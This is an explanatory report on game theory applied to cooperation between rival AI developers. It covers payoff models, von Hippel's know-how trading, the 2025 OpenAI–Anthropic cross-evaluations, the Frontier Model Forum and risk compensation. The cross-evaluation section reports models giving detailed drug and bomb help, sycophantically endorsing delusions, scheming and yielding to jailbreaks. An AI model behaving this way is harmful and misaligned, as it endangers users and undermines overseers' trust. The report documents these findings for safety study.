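# Cooperation between competing AI developers: when rivals help one another, and what game theory says about it

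## What helping a competitor means, and the games used to study it

Companies that build rival artificial intelligence (AI) systems compete for customers, researchers and the lead in capabilities, but they also help one another. They publish safety findings that rivals can use, test each other's models and, lately, talk about slowing down together. Most of the tools for studying this behaviour come from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

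In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, each ran its in-house safety tests on the other's public models. In August both published the faults they had found, and OpenAI (2025) described the exercise as the first of its kind. That same month, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools over an alleged breach of its terms of service, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. The two companies were on poor terms and sold similar products, but each spent staff time telling the other what to fix, which a firm that cared only about beating its rival would not obviously do.

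### Help and altruism

Helping a competitor means doing anything that raises its payoff, a number for how well things turn out for a player. A developer can share safety knowledge, such as a set of prompts that make a model misbehave, or capability knowledge, such as a training method that makes models stronger. It can also hold back, for example by delaying a release, which takes some pressure off everyone else, or it can put its own engineers to work on the rival's project. These kinds of help carry very different risks, and the risks vary even within safety. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) argue in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the risks and benefits of cooperation between states on safety depend on the specific area.

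Developers also have different reasons for helping. Some help benefits both sides at once. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports from Anthropic's side that OpenAI's results taught Anthropic about limitations in its own models, and that testing OpenAI's models helped Anthropic improve its tools. In other cases, the helper expects something in return later. A company that would suffer from a rival's accident can also benefit from helping that rival be safer. And a developer may help because it cares how the arrival of powerful AI turns out, whoever builds it.

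Few of these acts are altruistic. Biologists have had to be careful with the word, and West, Griffin and Gardner complain in *Social semantics* that researchers give the same term different meanings and use several terms for one idea. Foster (2008) classifies social acts by their effect on the actor's and the recipient's lifetime reproduction, so an animal that recoups its loss later has not made a sacrifice. Similarly, a firm's help is altruistic only if it leaves the firm worse off after one counts every later effect on it, including goodwill among regulators, easier hiring, lessons from the partner and a smaller chance of an industry-wide scandal.

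By that test, the 2025 exercise was probably not altruistic, since both companies reported getting something useful for a modest outlay. Most apparent generosity between firms fails the test for the same reason. One weakness of the test is that an outsider can nearly always imagine some later benefit to the helper, which is not evidence that the helper received it.

Helping a rival can be both altruistic and rational if the helper cares about the outcome. Suppose a developer wants advanced AI to arrive safely and does not much mind who builds it. If it helps a careful rival win, it loses revenue and standing but gets something it wants. The payoffs in a game can include anything a player wants, so helping may well be rational. The help is still altruistic, because the test for altruism counts only what happens to the helper itself, which here is the loss of revenue and standing.

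### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a new model ready. Each can hold its model back for full safety testing (cooperate) or release it immediately (defect). A developer's payoff is t if it alone defects, r if both cooperate, p if both defect, and s if it alone cooperates. In a prisoner's dilemma, t > r > p > s. The table uses t = 3, r = 2, p = 1 and s = 0, with A's payoff first in each cell and B's second.

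| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests its model, A gets 3 by shipping and 2 by testing. If B ships, A gets 1 by shipping and 0 by testing. A therefore does better by shipping whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both ship and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by testing. This joint defection is the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that some people take the game as a choice between selfishness and altruism. The payoffs fit that reading if the game ends there, because cooperating is then a sacrifice in which A always gives up 1 and B always gains 2.

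The stag hunt has a similar structure but quite different incentives. Its name comes from a passage in Rousseau in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Here r is the highest payoff and s the lowest, with t and p in between. The Stanford entry uses r = 4, t = p = 3 and s = 0.

| Stag hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
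| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Now A does best by cooperating if B cooperates and by defecting if B defects, so the game has two equilibria, and both players prefer the same one. What stands between them and it is doubt. Write q for the probability, in A's eyes, that B will cooperate. Cooperating is then the better bet for A when

q·r + (1 − q)·s > q·t + (1 − q)·p.

With these numbers, the condition becomes 4q > 3, so A should hunt the stag only if A is more than 75 percent sure that B will too. At even odds, A should hunt the hare.

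This is why people argue over which of the two games AI developers are in. In a stag hunt, anything that makes B's cooperation more credible, such as an inspection, can be enough to get A to cooperate. Trust doesn't help in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, because A defects even when it is certain that B will cooperate. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, argues that a large enough chance of a shared disaster turns the race into a stag hunt.

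### When the game repeats

Developers release new models several times a year and watch each other's releases, so a single round is a poor model of how they interact. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, A and B play the same game over and over. Each multiplies the next round's payoff by a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, the following round's by δ², and so on. Both use a strategy called grim trigger, which means they cooperate until either player defects, then defect forever. Slantchev (2004) works through this strategy step by step in *Game Theory*.

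A developer that keeps cooperating collects r in every round. The sum 1 + δ + δ² + … equals 1/(1 − δ), so its total is r/(1 − δ). A developer that defects now collects t once and p in every later round, a total of t + δp/(1 − δ). Cooperation holds if the first total is at least as large as the second:

r/(1 − δ) ≥ t + δp/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives r ≥ (1 − δ)t + δp, and collecting the terms in δ gives

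δ ≥ (t − r)/(t − p).

The numerator is what a player gains in the round when it cheats, and the denominator is how far its payoff falls afterwards, from t to p. Delaying the betrayal changes nothing, because the player faces the same comparison in any later round. The threat is also credible, because once each player expects the other to defect, defecting is its best reply.

With the numbers from the first table, δ must be at least (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or one half, for cooperation to hold. At δ = 0.6, steady cooperation is worth 2/0.4 = 5 and defection is worth 3 + 0.6/0.4 = 4.5, so cooperation holds. At δ = 0.4, the totals are about 3.3 and 3.7, so cooperation fails. Players must be more patient when the punishment is milder. Slantchev shows that if players resume cooperating after two rounds of punishment, δ must be at least about 0.62, and that with these payoffs a single round of punishment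 never deters defection.

δ can represent the probability of another round as well as a player's patience. The probability may be more relevant for AI developers, because a company that expects someone to win outright soon has a low δ however patient its managers are. Cooperation is even harder to sustain when both players know which round is the last. Neither can punish a defection in that round, so both defect. They then have no future cooperation to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they never cooperate.

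When the condition holds, cooperation is no longer altruistic, because a player can gain more from it in later rounds than it gives up now. But the condition does not guarantee that anyone cooperates. Suppose δ = 0.6 and each player chooses either grim trigger or permanent defection for the whole game. Two grim players get 5 each, and two permanent defectors get 2.5 each. If a permanent defector meets a grim player, the defector gets 4.5 and the grim player gets 1.5. These payoffs have the order of a stag hunt, so repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a game where doubt about the other player can prevent cooperation. By the inequality for q, A should start out cooperating only if it is more than two-thirds sure that B is also playing grim trigger.

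Laboratory evidence fits this rather well. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 15 papers in which 2,415 people played prisoner's dilemmas, most of them repeated games with a random end. Cooperation was more likely where it could be an equilibrium, but rates were high only where cooperating was also a safe choice for a player unsure what the other would do. For one set of payoffs, the formula implies that cooperation can be an equilibrium once the probability of another round reaches one third. At a probability of one half, however, only an estimated 50 percent or so of people cooperate in the opening round, even in their fifteenth repeated game. At about 0.9, the figure is 81 percent in the fifteenth game and 62 percent in the first. AI developers are in their first game and are unlikely to play a fifteenth, so 62 percent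 may be the better guide, though the behavior of laboratory subjects is weak evidence of what a board of directors will do.

### The first statement of the problem for AI companies

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, first set out the problem for AI companies in these terms in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They took the idea of a race to the bottom from a model by Armstrong and colleagues (2016). In such a race, one company cuts its spending on safety to move faster, and its rivals fall behind and cut theirs to catch up. The companies end up roughly where they would have been anyway, but with riskier products. The paper defines cooperation as maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safe development. Companies that do this can still compete over everything else.

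OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary for general readers, uses everyday examples to illustrate five factors that make cooperation more likely. The factors come from a payoff table like the ones above.

| Factor | What changes | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | q rises | Companies disclose what they invest in safety |
| Shared upside | r rises | Fraud and risk staff from different firms compare methods at joint events |
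| Low exposure | s rises | EU rules keep lead-soldered electronics off the market, so a maker that sticks with lead costs the others little |
| Low advantage | t falls | A non-standard USB plug fits hardly any device |
| Shared downside | p falls | After the Three Mile Island accident, the American nuclear industry founded its own inspection body |

The list matches the algebra in that a higher r, a lower t and a lower p each reduce the δ that the repeated game requires. Trust and exposure do not appear in that formula, but they determine whether a player dares to begin cooperating. A larger shared downside gives both sides a stronger reason to cooperate, but it also makes the outcome worse if both defect anyway.

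Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the argument assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, and that in many industries latecomers do better. Drug companies are also in a hurry but do not race to the bottom on safety, which they attribute to regulation and liability that already make those companies pay for unsafe products. They think one-round games make the outlook too gloomy, since real rivals meet repeatedly, but they add that very rapid progress in AI would make the contest more like a single round. The pressure to cut safety is greater when the front-runners are close, because a small cut might then decide who leads. They quote a promise OpenAI made in 2018, with such races in mind, to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) before OpenAI did.

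Payoff tables leave out the effects on people who aren't players. A price war, for example, is a prisoner's dilemma between sellers, but customers benefit from it, and competition law exists partly to stop sellers from escaping it. The table for two AI developers likewise lists only what the two developers get, so an outcome with a high payoff r for both can be good or terrible for everybody else.

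### Companies, AI systems and states

So far the players have been simplified companies. Askell and colleagues mostly treat them as if they were driven only by profit. They call this assumption a worst case and warn that treating companies this way can help make it true.

AI systems can also be players in these games. Agents built on rival companies' models can meet while working for different customers, and what an agent gains by cooperating, if it can be said to gain anything, may differ from what its maker gains. Two agents might therefore cooperate when their makers would rather they competed, or the reverse.

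Some experiments have people or AI models stand in for AI developers. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5, but unsafe choices raised that player's own risk of losing everything at the end. The opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind drove people to unsafe choices, and their measured risk preferences did not explain the results. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gave the same game to AI models, which played more extreme strategies than people did. This is evidence of how models behave when told to act as a company. It is weak evidence about companies themselves, and it does not settle how AI systems would treat each other when acting for themselves.

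Other models are about states, usually the United States and China, and writers often apply results about firms to states, or results about states to firms. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model profit-maximising firms and suggest that the model might also apply to the two countries. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* uses the same payoff table for the United States and China as for Anthropic and OpenAI.

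A result about states holds for firms only if the firms rank the four outcomes in the same order. The essay's table assumes that losing the race is as bad as winning it is good. That is plausible for a state that fears domination, but less so for a company whose owners lose their investment and whose staff find other jobs. The essay notes that if losing is less bad than winning is good, both sides prefer racing to a joint pause when the risk of disaster is low enough, so they have nothing to gain by cooperating. Firms may also give less weight to catastrophe than a state would because, as Askell and colleagues point out, a company cannot lose more than it can pay.

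The punishments in the game must also match those available to the players. Fudenberg and Koh cite proposals in which Washington and Beijing keep each other to an agreement by threatening to sabotage or destroy data centres. A company cannot lawfully make that threat, but it can speed up its own development, withdraw access to its products or stop sharing what it knows. It can also sue over a broken contract in a court with power over both parties, which neither government can do to the other.

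## Sharing knowledge with a rival

A company can punish a rival by no longer sharing knowledge, but only if the rival valued what it shared. Competitors in other industries shared knowledge long before AI companies existed. Engineers at rival steelworks phoned each other for advice, and Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, used a prisoner's dilemma to explain why their employers tolerated it.

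### Von Hippel's model

Von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, studied know-how, the practical expertise that engineers carry in their heads and that firms often treat as a trade secret. An engineer with a production problem calls an acquaintance at another firm. The acquaintance withholds anything vital to their own firm but shares what is merely useful if the caller seems able to return the favour, sometimes spending considerable time to help. They don't keep a record of these favours, but the caller is now obliged to help in return.

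Suppose that two competing firms each hold one piece of know-how that the other lacks. A piece earns its owner a profit of R if the rival has it too, and R + ΔR if the rival does not. The extra profit, ΔR, is the exclusivity premium. Each firm either shares its piece or keeps it secret, with these payoffs to the firm choosing the row:

| | Rival shares | Rival keeps its secret |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm shares** | r = 2R | s = R |
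| **Firm keeps its secret** | t = 2R + ΔR | p = R + ΔR |

If both firms share, each has two pieces of knowledge and no secrets, which is worth 2R. A firm that learns the rival's piece but hides its own gets 2R + ΔR, because it still earns the premium on the piece only it has. Secrecy beats sharing by exactly ΔR whether or not the rival shares, so in a single round a firm with any premium to protect keeps its piece secret.

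For this to be a prisoner's dilemma, the firms must also prefer joint sharing to joint secrecy, which requires 2R > R + ΔR, or R > ΔR. Von Hippel adds the usual second condition, 2r > t + s, which ensures that the firms would not do better by taking turns exploiting each other. This becomes 4R > 3R + ΔR, which also reduces to R > ΔR.

When R is the larger, von Hippel concludes, a policy of trading usually pays best in the long run. The condition for the repeated game with grim trigger makes this more exact:

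δ ≥ (t − r)/(t − p) = ΔR/R.

A firm that cheats keeps its premium once and then, in every later round, goes without the rival's next piece of know-how.

If R = 10 and ΔR = 4, then t = 24, r = 20, p = 14 and s = 10, and trade can last if δ is at least 0.4. At δ = 0.5, steady trading is worth 20/0.5 = 40, while cheating is worth 24 + 14 = 38. If ΔR rises to 12, each firm earns 22 when both keep their knowledge secret and only 20 when both share it, so neither wants the trade even if it trusts the other completely. The formula then gives a threshold of 1.2, which no discount factor can reach. The firms lose nothing by not trading, but their customers may.

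### Evidence from steelworks and aerospace firms

Von Hippel's main evidence comes from American steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces instead of making steel from ore. He chose the four largest of about 40 producers and six others at random, then interviewed plant managers and others who knew the production process, mostly by telephone. All ten firms traded know-how, some of them with direct competitors. Some trained a competitor's workers for free or sent employees to help set up unfamiliar equipment.

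An eleventh firm, Quanex, did not trade. Von Hippel added it because other firms had named it as the exception, so the usual summary of ten traders out of eleven slightly understates how common trading was. Quanex's managers said they had nothing to learn from the minimills, though some of the other firms disputed this. They also said their real competitors were makers of specialty steel, among whom secrecy was normal.

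The first of these reasons fits a small extension of the model. If the rival's know-how is worth R′ to the firm, which may differ from R, the condition for trade becomes δ ≥ ΔR/R′. A firm that expects to learn little from its rival therefore has little reason to share even a modest secret. The managers who did trade insisted on getting something back, and those at both Bayou Steel and Chaparral said the exchange "must be reciprocal". For AI, this suggests that a leader will trade technical knowledge more readily with a close competitor than with a laggard, although the laggard may need the help more.

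Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they normally shared most of what they knew with colleagues at rival firms. When an important government contract was coming up, they stopped sharing anything that might affect who won it, and they started again after the award. A competent rival could work out most of this know-how independently in a few months, which normally keeps ΔR low. Just before a deadline, the rival doesn't have those months, so ΔR rises sharply for the same know-how. AI developers may be in this position much of the time, since one of them nearly always has a release coming.

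Schrader (1990), in *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms*, followed up by surveying 294 technical managers in the minimill and specialty steel industries. In the preceding year, 83 percent had given technical information to someone at another steel firm. Only 2 percent of those asked for help by a colleague at another firm had never given any. Schrader argues that how much a firm loses by telling a rival something depends on how directly the two compete, whether the rival could easily learn it elsewhere, and whether it concerns something they compete on. Steel firms competed on quality, and their prices did not closely follow their costs, so a tip that improved a rival's product did more damage than one that lowered its production costs.

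Von Hippel could check who had invented what by asking several firms, but he had no such check on who had traded with whom. He trusted the accounts because the interviewees had independently given similar, detailed descriptions. But a manager whose engineers give secrets away has an obvious motive to call it trading. An engineer may help someone at a rival firm in order to gain a friend or a future job, and the engineer's own firm then bears the cost. One minimill earned an extra $140 a ton from a rolling technique, about half the cost of making a ton of ordinary wire rod in 1981, until its production staff angered the sales department by explaining the technique to a competitor at a trade meeting.

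Von Hippel did not measure R or ΔR either. He judged which was probably larger from the nature of the know-how, and he called his evidence from outside the minimills anecdotal. Schrader found that firms whose employees took part in these networks tended to perform better, but this may be because successful firms attract more requests for help. The steel and aerospace evidence makes the model plausible but is a weak test of it.

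### When the knowledge is about safety

In the model so far, a firm gains from its rival's knowledge only by learning it. A firm that shares safety knowledge can also benefit from how its rival uses it. Von Hippel touches on this when he lists chemical companies sharing information about the hazards of dioxin as a case where spreading knowledge may help competition, but his model doesn't include this benefit. The extension that follows is original to this report.

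Suppose an accident at the rival would also hurt the giver, because regulators would restrict the whole industry, customers would lose confidence in all AI products, or the damage would reach everyone. Let B be the benefit the giver gets when the rival uses the safety knowledge. Sharing now adds B to the giver's payoff whatever the rival does, so r becomes 2R + B and s becomes R + B, while t and p stay the same.

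Sharing costs ΔR and brings back B. If B > ΔR, then r > t and s > p, and the firm does better by sharing even with a rival that will never share anything in return. This one-way giving is not altruistic, since the giver comes out ahead. If B is smaller than ΔR, the firm needs something in return, but less than before, because the condition for lasting trade is now

δ ≥ (ΔR − B)/R.

In the earlier case, where R = 10 and ΔR = 12, the firms would not trade. But if a serious accident at the rival would cost the giver 500, and the shared technique lowers the probability of that accident by one percentage point, then B = 5. Joint sharing then pays 25, compared with 22 for joint secrecy, and trade can last if δ is at least 0.7. One-way giving would pay only if the technique lowered the probability by more than 2.4 percentage points.

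B can be negative. If a small accident would embarrass only the rival and send its customers to the giver, a purely commercial firm would rather let it happen. B also shrinks if the rival responds to the improvement by taking more risk, which economists call risk compensation. B includes only the benefit to the giver, which may be very small even when a technique prevents a great deal of harm to the public. Companies that follow this rule will therefore withhold some knowledge that everyone else would want them to share.

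Many safety techniques also improve the product, and these are the most likely to fail the test. A collection of prompts that trick models into giving dangerous advice helps a rival fix its model but wins it few customers, so ΔR is small. A training method that stops a model from making things up also prevents harm, but law firms and hospitals pay for that reliability, and a developer that alone has the method can charge for it. The method might cut the rival's accident risk by more than the prompts would, yet stay secret because its ΔR is so much larger. Schrader's steel managers faced the same difference between a tip on quality and a tip on cost.

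OpenAI concluded from its 2025 exchange with Anthropic that reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, improves both safety and general capabilities. A company that knew better than its rivals how to make models reason would have good commercial reasons not to share that knowledge.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged in 2025

The cross-tests that Anthropic and OpenAI published in August 2025 are a good case to apply the model to, because both companies described what they gave and got. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the last two of which are reasoning models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company contributed its researchers' time, its private tests and an account of the faults it found in the other's models. Each also relaxed some of its own models' external safety filters, because they would have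 blocked the tests.

Anthropic ran its side of the testing in June and early July, partly with an automated auditor, a version of Claude that held thousands of simulated conversations with the models. Anthropic found none of the models, including its own, to be egregiously misaligned, meaning badly at odds with what their developers intend. On most tests o3 did as well as Anthropic's best models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, particularly when the simulated customer's instructions encouraged them to comply. In those cases they gave detailed help with making drugs and bombs, often after one direct request. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, and in the worst cases they came to endorse apparent delusions.

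OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. Both Claude models matched o3's perfect score in a test of keeping a password secret. They resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training) less well than o3 and o4-mini did. In tests of factual accuracy, they declined to answer as much as 70 percent of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more things up. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest overall rates of scheming, or covertly working against instructions.

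These results are more useful for identifying the models' faults than for ranking the models. Bowman and colleagues, reporting for Anthropic, note that they tested OpenAI's models with software built for Claude, which caused GPT-4o and o3 to make clear errors in using tools in about 6 percent of the conversations. OpenAI's tests probably favoured Claude too, because one set reused attacks that people had discovered by probing OpenAI's own models.

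Neither company gave the other much of commercial value. Both used interfaces that any outside programmer can pay to use, and both tested only models already on sale. Anthropic did not have access to GPT-5, OpenAI's next flagship, during the tests. It also could not run tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, although OpenAI's report quotes passages of Claude's reasoning. In the game-theoretic model, ΔR was therefore low for both companies.

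There were still risks. A company that relaxes its filters for a competitor may see that competitor publish the worst output. The two companies exchanged results before publication to reduce the chance of serious misunderstandings. Each also had to publish findings that favored the other. Anthropic told potential customers that o3 was at least as well aligned as its own models, and OpenAI told them that Claude was better at following the right instructions. A company with access to a rival's models can also collect their answers, which it might use to train its own.

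The gains also seem to have been modest. OpenAI said it was already working on most of the weaknesses Anthropic found, though Anthropic's tests also covered less conventional areas such as whistleblowing by models. Both companies pointed to improvements in their newer models, but neither identified a fix it had made because of the other's findings. There is therefore little evidence that the exchange made any model safer, and what there is comes from the companies themselves.

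The exchange also took more effort than a phone call between steel engineers. OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run, but Bowman and colleagues complained of substantial logistics and expected joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing. They thought that publishing test materials, as Anthropic was doing with several of its own, might reach more developers with less effort. Publication makes sense where B exceeds ΔR, because it needs no partner. However, a company that publishes its knowledge can no longer withhold it from a rival that shares nothing.

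### Attempts at a second round

OpenAI and Anthropic later discussed making the arrangement formal. The Information revealed the talks in September 2026 in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. The Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 reported in *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* that the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year. Under the proposal, each company would let the other test its commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, and neither would keep the other's data.

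Press accounts differ on what happened next. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* and Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, both reported that the companies were negotiating, and Rai cautioned that the terms might change. Two days later, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the deal had reached the contract stage and then fallen through. The Information's own headline used the word "neared", which fits Ehsan's version somewhat better, but the matter is not settled.

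Rivals use these terms to try to keep ΔR down. A promise not to keep data makes it harder to train on the other company's answers, and leaving out unreleased models protects whatever lead a company has. But outsiders haven't seen the faults of unreleased models, and finding a fault before release is more valuable than finding it afterwards. Excluding these models therefore removes a good part of B, even though it makes the deal commercially tolerable.

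One way around this is to share with someone who doesn't compete. Von Hippel expected firms to share freely with non-rivals so long as the information did not leak, and he found that electric and gas utilities serving separate regions did share extensively. In November 2026, OpenAI named four independent evaluators that would get deep access to its internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the evaluation, they can see source code, training data and unfinished models. OpenAI probably wouldn't show Anthropic the same things. OpenAI said this work also supported a commitment it had made under a White House accord, so the arrangement isn't evidence of what a company would do unprompted.

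Less formal cooperation may have continued alongside the talks. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told a briefing in Washington that the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026). His statement is too vague to show what any of the companies contributed.

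### The Frontier Model Forum

AI developers exchange safety knowledge most regularly through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025, all the member companies signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists them as flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats to models, such as attempts to steal or manipulate them; and dangerous capabilities, for example in biological weapons, cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

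Before the agreement, the Forum had tried a simpler approach. It alerted researchers at other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on how people were misusing its models. Such warnings are useful because a jailbreak that works on one model may work on another. The company that discovered the jailbreak also gains almost nothing by being the only one to know about it.

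The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety or security, including testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. It also warns that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear a competitive disadvantage, a regulatory penalty or legal liability.

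In von Hippel's terms, the limits on use are an attempt to lower ΔR by contract, since the rival may learn the secret but may not use it to build a better product. How well this works must depend on the kind of information. A list of attackers is of little use for anything but defence. But the permitted uses also include creating artificial training data to close known safety gaps, and a model trained on this data may well be more reliable for ordinary customers. A company would find it hard to prove that a rival improved its product by misusing shared information. In *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online discussion among people concerned with AI safety, one commenter complained that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how anyone enforces it. The same commenter thought that a private channel could still help, because a company's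 lawyers and press officers may approve sharing research with a rival even when they would not approve publishing it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols by February 2026. The Forum had also used this material to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve legitimate or harmful ends. In May it said that the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member companies. It did not name any of the improvements, perhaps for good reason, but the claim has the same weakness as the steel managers' interviews because the participants are reporting on themselves.

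In June 2026, Chris Meserole, who runs the Forum, told a congressional subcommittee that companies need clear guidance on what security information they can share under antitrust and export control law (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Until they have it, sharing carries a legal risk even where ΔR is close to zero.

Non-members do not take part, although the Forum plans to try sharing with other leading AI developers. Von Hippel noted that firms can profit by forming such a club, and imagined American or Japanese chipmakers trading know-how among themselves but not with foreigners. Something similar happened in April 2026, when Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* described the three companies using the Forum to help detect adversarial distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on their models' answers without permission.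 OpenAI confirmed that it was involved, while Anthropic and Google declined to comment.

Here B is largely commercial. A cheap copy of one company's model takes customers from all three, so each gains when the others catch the copiers. The companies also have a safety reason to cooperate. Meserole told the subcommittee that distillation transfers a model's capabilities but not its safeguards. Because both motives favor cooperation, it is hard to tell from the companies' cooperation how much they would give up for safety alone.

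### Early access for defence

Anthropic has gone further by letting competitors use a model before its general release. In April 2026 it gave a group of organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, at the time its most capable model, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had similar tools. The launch partners listed in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* include three of its competitors in AI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, but not OpenAI.

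Anthropic also extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, promised up to $100 million in usage credits and said it would share what it learned with the whole industry. *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported that by late May Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. The bottleneck had shifted from finding flaws to checking, disclosing and patching them. In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants.

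This is clearly help, and on a larger scale than the cross-tests. When a rival repairs its operating system or cloud service, the company that helped gets part of the benefit, since its staff and customers depend on the same software. The programme also put Anthropic's newest model in front of large potential customers, so it is hard to tell how much of the return was B and how much was marketing. Anthropic probably gave up little, because the partners could use the model for defensive work, but using a model does not reveal how it was built.

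Even so, ordinary access can be worth protecting. In August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX, which also builds the Grok models, that it would stop supplying models to a coding tool SpaceX owns because it was not confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reported that the two companies agreed in December to continue, with stronger protections on how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their output. This was a commercial sale, much like the formal licences that von Hippel found in the oil and chemical industries, where know-how was too valuable for engineers to trade informally.

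## How safety help can raise the total risk

A developer that gives safety knowledge to a rival reduces the danger only if the rival then has fewer accidents. The rival may instead use the knowledge to release stronger models sooner, which is an example of risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation*, an online essay, takes its first example from the economist Sam Peltzman, who concluded in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

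### A worked example

Suppose a developer chooses a speed x between 0 and 1, where 1 is as fast as it can go. It gains x from its speed. It also risks a disaster, with probability x²/(2σ), where σ is the quality of its safety knowledge. A disaster costs the developer 4. These numbers are illustrative and come from no published model. The expected payoff is

x − 4·x²/(2σ) = x − 2x²/σ.

As the developer speeds up, its gain rises at a rate of 1 and its expected loss rises at a rate of 4x/σ. It therefore speeds up until these rates are equal, at x = σ/4, or until it reaches full speed.

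| Safety knowledge σ | Speed the developer chooses | Disaster probability | Disaster probability if speed stayed at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 1 | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| 8 | 1 | 6.3% | 0.4% |

Up to σ = 4, each doubling of safety knowledge doubles the risk. Beyond that, the developer is already at full speed, so each doubling halves the risk, but the risk doesn't return to 3.1 percent until σ reaches 16. A gift of safety knowledge therefore raises the risk while the receiver is still limiting its speed, and lowers it after that.

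This can turn the giver's benefit from sharing (B in the previous section) into a loss. For example, suppose a giver would lose 500 from a disaster at the rival. If its help doubles σ from 1 to 2 and the rival's speed does not change, the giver's expected loss falls by about 8. If the rival speeds up as in the table, the expected loss rises by about 16, and the giver also faces a faster competitor.

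The receiver is better off in either case. Its own payoff rises from 0.125 to 0.25 when σ goes from 1 to 2, which is why it speeds up. If a disaster causes outsiders a loss of E, the same gift adds 0.125 to the developer's payoff and about 0.031E to the outsiders' expected loss. The gift therefore does net harm once E exceeds 4, which is when outsiders bear more than half of the total loss. In the worst AI accidents that people worry about, E would be far above 4.

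But compensation happens only if the receiver bears enough of the loss. If this developer lost only 0.5 in a disaster, it would already be at full speed at σ = 1, with a disaster probability of 50 percent, and better safety knowledge could only lower that probability. So safety knowledge is most certain to help when it goes to a developer that was already ignoring the danger, and most companies would not want to help that kind of rival.

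A receiver can also respond by doing less safety work of its own, which would reduce the benefit of a gift even if the receiver's speed stayed the same. *Notes on risk compensation* calls this crowding out and does not include it in its model.

### What competition adds

The developer in the example has no rival. Robert Trager, who studies international relations and AI governance, and four co-authors added one in their safety-performance tradeoff model. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* introduces the model with a hypothetical puzzle. Researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every relevant company and government about it, but several years later, the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before.

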